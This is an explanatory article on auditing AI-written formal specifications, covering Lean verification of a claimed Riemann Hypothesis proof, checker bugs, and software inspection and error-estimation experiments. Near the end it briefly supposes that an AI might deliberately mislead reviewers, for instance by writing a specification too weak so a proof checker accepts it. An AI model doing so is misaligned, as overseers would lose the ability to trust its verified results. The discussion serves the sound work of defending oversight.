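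These results support using models for repairs but are weaker evidence that people are good at finding errors. The study measured the models against the annotators' majority view, so it could not measure how often the annotators were wrong. Two coders who recorded what each of the 405 questions meant also disagreed at first on 179 of them (44 percent), though they resolved nearly all of these through discussion. Gathani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether ordinary users can read and correct the specifications, and call such a test the essential next step.

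The models they tested are also no longer the best available. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found mistakes in 11 of the *Annals* formalizations after people had reviewed them, but the person who reviewed the 300 Lean problems found 21 with errors that tests and AI judges had missed. People and AI can each catch errors that the other misses, so relying on people alone to find them is hard to justify. Neither project shows how many errors remained after both people and AI had checked.

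### What older experiments can add

Evidence on whether people notice errors in AI-written specifications therefore comes mainly from one experiment with short Python assertions. No signaling engineers, doctors or other domain experts in these studies were asked to review an AI-written safety specification for their own field.

Some results from older experiments should also apply to AI-written specifications, because a formula means the same thing whoever wrote it. If people misread "until" in a formula written by a human, they will probably misread it in one written by a language model. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students had the most trouble with operations that did not cover every situation. Generated specifications also omit conditions of this kind, and reviewers may well miss the omissions. Reviewers' confidence may also be unreliable, since it was a poor guide to accuracy in the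 experiments with games and in the one with assertions.

The exact error rates are unlikely to carry over, since the tasks and notations differ too much. The older experiments also can't show whether people trust a specification more or less when they know an AI wrote it. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that trust in AI may have made participants too willing to accept assertions, but they had no comparison group that saw human-written assertions. Siu and colleagues found a similar bias with no AI involved.

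The errors that reach a reviewer in practice are probably harder to see than those in most experiments, because teams usually discard generated specifications that fail to compile, fail a test or that another model flags as wrong. This removes many of the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtler ones.

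## How to audit what an AI has formalized

Having an AI write the formal text could undermine an audit in several ways. The AI can write more than anyone can read, and the people responsible for the system no longer learn about it by writing the specification. The text looks competent, which encourages reviewers to approve it. An AI that checks the text may also share the mistakes of the AI that wrote it. Researchers have proposed solutions to each problem, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

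### Keeping the statement small

The volume of text matters less when a program can check the proof, as with xv6, because people then need to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. They should settle both before the AI starts work, because an AI that writes the statement along with the proof could make the statement easier to prove.

*Lean* (2026), a talk by the language's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes an AI that converted the compression library zlib to Lean. The AI proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data smaller than about a gigabyte. The theorem takes three lines, but two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation without compressing anything, so even a short theorem can leave out what people want.

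The formalized theorem may also be the wrong one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from a project that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started, discusses the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, 290 of the papers came with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who heard that Lean had checked the code could easily assume that it had checked the paper's main result.

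### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

The best example of a small, fixed statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes the release as 175,187 files of Lean code with no comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and he chose not to publish a prose version of more than 250,000 pages.

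The next day, the developers and users of Lean and of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four criteria from the Xena post:

1. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct.
2. The library compiles.
3. The code proves that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Only the first requires people to judge what a formal text means. Alpöge used a statement that was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on the project that produced it. The definition fits on one line. It says that the real part of a complex number s is 1/2 if:

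- the zeta function is 0 at s;
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n;
- s is not 1.

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians already know the function is 0. The third excludes the one point where the function has no value, because Lean assigns it a value there anyway.

A single wrong symbol could ruin even this definition. If n could be any complex number, every s would equal −2(n + 1) for some n, so the second condition would never hold and the hypothesis would be trivially true. The line also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which depends on many others. One reason to trust these definitions is that Loeffler and Stoll used them to prove a known result, Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions.

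The third criterion guards against a library defining its own `RiemannHypothesis` to mean something trivial and proving that instead. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement.

For the fourth criterion, volunteers exported the proof as plain data, so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere, and ran several checkers on it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public log. It had these results by late evening, UTC, on the first day:

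| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard ones |
| Lean's official checker, module by module | Accepted |
| nanoda, a separate checker, on the full export | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, another checker, on the full export | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| con-leche, comparing the statements | All five match |
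| Older version of con-leche | Declined, because it did not support one construction in the proof |
| Lean's official checker on the full export | Still running |
| comparator, the other comparison tool, from start to finish | Statements matched; proof check still running |

The log lists unfinished runs, so readers can compare it with what others claim. The joint statement of November 21 lists Lean's official checker among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but according to Maier, that checker's runs on the full export still had no verdict the next morning. The communities may have relied on someone else's run. The discrepancy is minor because the official checker had already accepted every module separately.

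Using several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. But several checkers can still accept the same invalid proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Both Lean's official checker and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had copied the design of that part.

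Lean's developers have since added con-leche, a checker with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close human supervision. The same family of AI models therefore helped write the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and one of its checkers. This overlap is less worrying because Lean's official checker accepted con-leche's proof and nanoda has a different author.

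### Why safety specifications lack an agreed statement

The verification took about a day because people had already agreed on the statement. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis, so many experts know exactly how it should be stated. The hypothesis also doesn't describe the physical world, and it will never need updating. A safety specification is usually written for one system, and few people have read it. Those readers may disagree about what it should require, and the specification relies on a world model that can be wrong or out of date.

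Even famous mathematical problems can lack an agreed formal statement, and a proof checker can't settle disputes over what counts as a solution. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof passed Lean's checks, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports a dispute over whether it answers the original question. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, raises a similar objection to OpenAI's later result in particle physics. OpenAI presented that result as part of another prize problem, but the problem's official description excludes such a weak existence proof unless it also establishes further properties.

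Software for AI oversight can also differ from its formal description. Anthropic's FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Its developers proved properties of the protocol in Lean, but they don't promise that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

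The amount people have to read can also grow with the project. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how AI agents translated the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of Lean. The translation is about as long as the Riemann Hypothesis proof, but every definition and theorem in it has to match its source. A detailed world model is more like this translation than the proof, because a mistake in any of its definitions could affect safety.

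Industries could still agree on some statements. Railways could vet `G(train_in → gate_down)` once and use it at every level crossing, though someone would have to check the speeds, distances and closing times at each one.

### Having people write the requirements and examples

People often find mistakes while writing, as the Rockwell-Collins engineers did with their tables. To keep some of this benefit, people can write the requirements in their own words, with a few example runs, before an AI writes any formulas. For the crossing, a signaling engineer might write:

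| Train on the road | Gate fully closed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 s | 10 to 25 s | acceptable |
| 15 to 20 s | 25 to 40 s | unacceptable |
| 15 to 20 s | from 10 s on, forever | unacceptable |

A computer can test every draft against these verdicts. The faulty rule, `G(train_in → F gate_down)`, permits the second run, so it fails the test before anyone reads it. The corrected rule still permits the third run, so the team knows it needs another rule about reopening the gate.

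Examples may also help the AI, since models in the AuXSpec experiments scored higher with test cases in the prompt. There is only indirect evidence that writing examples makes people better auditors, because the reading experiments did not compare people who had written the requirements with people who had not. Examples also cover only the situations their writer thought of.

### Asking questions that separate the readings

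In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who simply read AI-written assertions missed about half of the wrong ones. With TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft researchers, users judge individual tests instead. A language model writes several candidate programs from an English description, along with tests that each pair an input with an expected output. The user says whether a test shows what they want, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

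If each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, k candidates take about log₂ k questions, so three questions are enough for eight.

In a 2024 user study by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 15 programmers were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly when they used TiCoder, which asks users to approve or reject tests of what the code should do. They also reported less mental effort. The study was small and concerned code rather than safety specifications. The method should also work with example runs that one reading of a rule allows and another forbids, but it can't reveal a mistake that every candidate formalization shares.

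### Comparing independent formalizations

Formalizations by different authors are less likely to share a mistake. Two people, or two AI systems from different developers, can formalize the same requirement without seeing each other's work. A tool then tries to prove that the two formulas, φ and ψ, are equivalent (φ ↔ ψ). If they are not, an expert can examine a run that satisfies only one of them and judge whether the requirement should allow it.

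Suppose each author gets 10 percent of formulas wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1 percent of the time, and they would rarely make the same mistake. But an ambiguous requirement can lead both to the same mistake. Two authors who read "when a train is in the crossing, the gate comes down" could each add the extra `F`, and the equivalence proof would succeed. It would also succeed if the formulas were identical but the authors took `gate_down` to mean different things, so they need to agree on the meaning of each symbol first.

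Gomes and Kontorovich give a second Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*. It uses η, a function related to the zeta function, and requires that if η(s) = 0 and the real part of s is between 0 and 1, then the real part is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll write that they have not tried to prove this equivalent to their own statement. The two functions have the same zeros in that region, but a proof would also have to show that the zeta function has only the trivial zeros outside it.

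Volunteers also tested Mathlib's statement by deriving a familiar consequence. They combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which concerns the sum of a number's divisors and is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. If Mathlib's statement had been trivially true by mistake, the existing formalization would have been enough to prove Robin's inequality without Alpöge's work, and someone would have solved the problem by accident.

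Teams can do the same with safety rules. The correct crossing rule implies that if the gate is not fully closed, no train is on the road. A signaling engineer would expect this consequence, and a prover would show that it doesn't follow from the faulty rule.

### How translation back into English can hide an error

Another way to check a formula is to have a language model translate it back into English and compare the result with the original requirement. This check can miss an error, because one English sentence may fit several formulas. Suppose the requirement is "when a train is in the crossing, the gate comes down" and an AI formalizes it incorrectly. A second AI could still translate the faulty rule back into the original sentence, just as it could a correct one.

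Meaningful names such as `train_in` and `gate_down` make a model more likely to describe the usual railway rule instead of the one it was given. The risk is greater if the model has also seen the original requirement.

A team can reduce the problem by withholding the requirement from the translator, replacing names with letters, and using a fixed phrase for each operator. The faulty rule would then read "whenever p is true, q is true then or at some later time". This wording preserves the error, but a reader still has to notice it. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, even exact English comments did not make people more accurate. The error would be harder to overlook in an example where a train crosses in front of an open gate.

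### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British research funder where Dalrymple worked, is paying for tools that could make some of these methods routine. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme's current director published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann argues that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these carefully.

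Under the plan, AI agents would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. The database could require a proof before accepting a change. If two agents' changes conflicted, it would identify the constraint they violated instead of the lines that differed. People would presumably read these objects through views generated by software, and they would have to trust that software too. Requiring proofs would not keep out the crossing's faulty rule, because a correct controller provably satisfies it.

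A separate part of the programme is to build the interaction layer through which people direct and audit the agents' work. Ammann wants tools that:

- help people put unstated requirements into words;
- show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions;
- record where each choice came from;
- compare observations with the world model while a system runs.

The last of these could detect a train traveling at 70 m/s when the model allows at most 40.

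These are still aims. Ammann writes that a small team will be able to audit a much larger group of agents if the interaction work succeeds, but reports no experiment in which people found more errors with the new tools. The plan's main precedent is an earlier American project in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems. That result supports verification rather than the proposed auditing methods.

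The company HASH leads the interaction work. In *Safeguarded AI*, its chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), describes existing software and projects with chemical and biopharmaceutical firms, but gives no measurements of how well people audit with the software. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it may still produce them.

### Letting AI systems do part of the audit

The main argument for AI auditors is that they can search far more text than people can and sometimes find errors that people missed, as they did in 11 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. Many of their findings are also easy to check. If an AI produces a run in which a train passes an open gate, a computer can confirm that the rule permits it and an engineer can judge whether it matters. A mistaken warning wastes time but does not make the system less safe. Sutherland checked the Riemann Hypothesis proof with Claude Code, an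 AI coding tool, and published the files and commands so others could repeat the checks.

An AI's report that it found nothing wrong is much harder to check. The AI may have misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way as the author, especially if the author is the same model. People may also read less carefully once an AI has approved a text, which would remove the protection a second reader should provide.

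An AI might mislead its reviewers on purpose, so the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code that tries to trick users, and recommends the strictest checks. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, considers the danger theoretical so far, and writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But an AI could cheat without a bug if it wrote the specification, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of a rule that is too weak.

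AI auditors are most useful for finding counterexamples, comparing independent formalizations and tracing assumptions. Their approval should count for little unless it comes with something that people or a proof checker can verify. People should keep control of the requirements and the meaning of each symbol, and decide for themselves which example runs are acceptable.

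## Measuring what a review has missed

Reviewers who report no further errors may have found them all, or they may be unable to see the rest. Software engineers have studied how to organize reviews to find more errors, and how to use the results to estimate how many remain. Most of their evidence comes from requirements documents, program code and spreadsheets, not from world models.

### Questions that reviewers have to answer

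*Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes how design reviews usually went at the time. Reviewers received a mass of documents three or four weeks ahead, read what they could, and then attended a presentation and a large discussion. Nobody was responsible for any particular part. Reviewers who felt unsure or intimidated could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

On the A-7 flight program, where SCR tables began, Parnas and Weiss had the designers question the reviewers instead of the other way around. The reviewers had to answer in writing, using the document. One question was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" If the designers had asked only whether such an assumption existed, a reviewer could have answered "yes" without reading the document.

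Different reviewers received different questions. For the software that handled the aircraft's devices, people who knew such devices, whether or not they were programmers, checked that each assumption would also hold for likely replacements. Programmers with experience of the devices looked for missing assumptions. Other avionics programmers checked that the assumptions agreed with the functions, and Parnas and Weiss thought that not knowing the devices might help them. A few people also reviewed the whole design to look for any problems the questions did not cover.

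For the level crossing, the questions might be:

- What is the worst run that this rule allows? (error A, the extra `F`)
- What does a train do if the gate is up, and how far does it need to stop? (error B, trains that wait)
- Which rule makes the gate rise again, and how soon? (error C, the missing rule)
- How fast is the fastest train on this line today, and where did you look it up? (error D, the outdated speed)

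A reviewer inclined to accept what they read would find it hard to answer these questions without noticing a problem. But someone has to think of reopening the gate before they can write a question about it. The question about the worst run takes less foresight to write.

Parnas and Weiss say they found many more errors this way than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts and had no comparison group.

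### Reading for one kind of fault

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested a related idea on 48 graduate students in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. Porter and Votta repeated the test with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies, in a paper also titled *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

The participants worked in teams of three on two specifications, written mostly in SCR tables. One described a water-level monitor and had 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26 known faults. None of the faults were planted. Each person searched alone for up to two hours, and then the team met for up to two hours to agree on a list of faults.

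Everyone received a list of fault types. Some teams received nothing else, and some also received a checklist of detailed questions. In the remaining teams, each member followed a scenario, a step-by-step procedure for finding one kind of fault. One member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
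|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault types only | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Scenario teams found the most faults in every column, although their procedures addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered. Checklists, the usual method in industry, did not help. Even at the best average, teams missed more than 40 percent of the known faults, and the researchers may have missed others.

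The professionals found fewer faults than the students, who were taking a course in formal methods, which may have helped them with the tables. The figures for professionals are also uncertain, since each is an average of only two inspections.

Overall, the meetings did not increase the number of faults found. Teams of professionals discovered 5.0 percent of the faults during the meeting but left off their lists 6.7 percent that a member had found alone. An audit should therefore keep each reviewer's own list.

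The advantage of scenarios is less certain than the table suggests. Teams that used scenarios in the first round had to use them again in the second, so Porter and Votta could not rule out that those teams were simply better. In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) independently repeated the experiment and found no advantage for scenarios, but they did confirm that meetings do not raise the detection rate.

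### Adding more reviewers

In an N-fold inspection, N separate teams review the same document and combine their findings. Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, gave nine teams a requirements document, with planted faults, for a system that controls railroad traffic. *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, reports that a single team found an average of 35.1 percent of the faults and all nine together found 77.8 percent.

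Kantorowitz and colleagues ran similar experiments with a two-page document for a costume shop and a three-page one for a missile launcher. Student teams that had 40 minutes to review the costume shop document did about as well as teams that had 20, so more time would probably not have helped them.

Panko's experiments with spreadsheets gave higher rates. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students search a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. They found 63 percent of the errors alone and 83 percent in groups of three. The groups only pooled the errors their members had already found. Students who worked alone were also overconfident. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment with program code, in which individuals found only 23 percent of planted errors and teams of three found 44 percent.

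The last column below is a calculation that assumes every error is equally hard to find. If one reader or team found a fraction p of the errors, n working independently would together find 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of them.

| Material | One reader or team | Combined result | Expected if all errors were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 23% | 44% (3 people) | 54% |
| Spreadsheet | 63% | 83% (3 people) | 95% |
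| Railroad requirements | 35% | 78% (9 teams) | 98% |
| Costume shop requirements | 39% | 83% (7 teams) | 97% |
| Missile launcher requirements | 36% | 76% (8 teams) | 97% |

The combined result is below the calculated one in every row, probably because some errors are much harder to find than others, so additional readers mostly find the same easy ones. In one costume-shop experiment, all seven teams missed three of the 18 planted faults. If the numbering of the results matches the paper's list of faults, all three were faults of omission.

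Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a model in which even an unlimited number of teams of final-year students would find only about 80 percent of the faults, and teams of first-year students about 60 percent. These limits are rough because they depend on what a handful of teams happened to miss. For professionals, they guess 90 percent. Porter and Votta's figures show that students caught more faults than professionals, but Kantorowitz and colleagues cite them as finding the reverse.

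### Estimating the errors that remain

Seeding means planting known errors before a review to measure how many the reviewers catch. Suppose a team plants 20 errors in the crossing's model, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 real ones. They caught 12/20 = 60 percent of the planted errors. If they caught the same share of the real ones, the model had 9/0.6 = 15 real errors, and the review missed 6.

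This estimate is imprecise even if the method's assumption is correct. With only 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate is 36 to 81 percent, which implies between 11 and 25 real errors.

Kantorowitz and colleagues point out that the planted errors must also be representative of the real ones. A program that makes small changes to a specification can plant errors easily, but a changed symbol may be much easier to notice than the omission of pedestrians. Past accidents and earlier audits would be a better source of errors. The team must also list the errors it plants and remove them all afterwards.

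Capture–recapture can estimate the number of missed errors without planted ones. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by checking how many animals from one catch turn up in the next. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer's 10 errors are half of the total. The estimated total is therefore 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 remain.

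The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 10 easy errors, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.9, and 10 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average, each reviewer finds 10 errors, 8.2 of which the other also finds. The estimate is then 10 × 10/8.2, or about 12, although the true number is 20.

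Experiments confirm that this problem occurs in practice. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four reviewers, no capture–recapture model is accurate enough and the underestimate is substantial. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates to the method's assumptions, and propose a correction based on experience. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) reports that correcting estimates by their errors in earlier reviews also has limits. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, conclude that more experience of using the method in practice is still needed.

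Dividing up the search also interferes with capture–recapture. If one reviewer looks only for missing rules and another only for wrong numbers, they will have almost no errors in common, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total number of errors. A team that wants to use both methods needs several people to answer the same questions.

### Errors that nobody can see

Neither method counts errors that no reviewer can see. Suppose a model has 30 errors, of which 10 are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently finds each of the other 20 with probability 0.75. On average, two reviewers would find 15 errors each, with 11.25 in common. Capture–recapture would then estimate the total as 15 × 15/11.25 = 20, which leaves out the 10 invisible errors. Seeding gives the same estimate if all the planted errors are visible.

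Adding a third reviewer hardly helps, because the three together still miss 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.25³, or 34 percent, of the errors. Each reviewer finds half of the errors on average, so someone who assumed all errors were equally hard to find would expect three reviewers to miss only 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. A team could therefore estimate that almost no errors remained because three careful reviews agreed closely, even though the reviews had missed a third of them.

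Reviewers can all miss an error because they misread a formula in the same way, because none of them knows the relevant fact, or because the error is an omission. Panko notes that spreadsheet-checking software is unlikely to detect a cost that the developer forgot to include, since nothing in the spreadsheet represents it.

The errors that reviewers find can depend on what they are told to look for. In one of Kantorowitz and colleagues' experiments, the instructor forgot to tell the students to look for missing information and functions too. The students found few such faults, and the researchers discarded the experiment. The result is still useful for audits because it suggests that reviewers asked only to "find the errors" can miss a whole category of them.

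A single catch rate can hide differences between kinds of error. If reviewers find 11 of 12 planted wrong numbers but only 1 of 8 planted omissions, their overall rate is still 60 percent. A team should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of error and treat any kind it did not plant as unmeasured.

Researchers can measure an AI reviewer's catch rate in a similar way. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated critic on AI-generated videos in which one annotator had recorded 304 flaws, mostly violations of physics or of the prompt. The critic caught 228 of them, or 75 percent. Flaws the annotator missed do not count against the critic, and the test did not measure false alarms.

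If an AI keeps revising a world model, a single measurement of what reviewers miss soon becomes outdated. A team could plant a few errors in each batch of changes and track how many its reviewers catch. This is only a proposal, and as with any seeding, the planted errors might be easier to see than the AI's own.

### Which methods find the crossing's errors

A reviewer who uses a different method from the others is more likely to find an error they cannot see. The table shows which methods expose each of the crossing's four errors. "Yes" means that the method exposes the error even if nobody suspected it beforehand, as long as someone looks at the result.

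| Method | A: extra `F` | B: trains wait | C: no reopening rule | D: outdated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the formal text | if the reader understands `F` | if the reader knows how trains brake | rarely | if the reader knows the new speed |
| Register of requirements and assumptions | no | if someone recorded the assumption | if someone wrote down the requirement | if the owner hears of the change |
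| Satisfiability and consistency checks | no | no | no | no |
| Vacuity check | only if trains never stop coming | no | no | no |
| Changing the controller | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Changing the specification | yes | no | no | no |
| Showing experts runs that the rule allows | yes | if a run shows a train waiting | yes, if the run continues after the train has gone | if someone asks for a train at 70 m/s |
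| Comparing the model with current data | no | no | no | yes |

No method reliably finds all four. Changing the controller finds three, and comparing the model with current data finds only the outdated speed.

Together, these two methods would find all four errors in this example, but both could miss a symbol with the wrong meaning, such as a `gate_down` that records the command instead of the gate's position.
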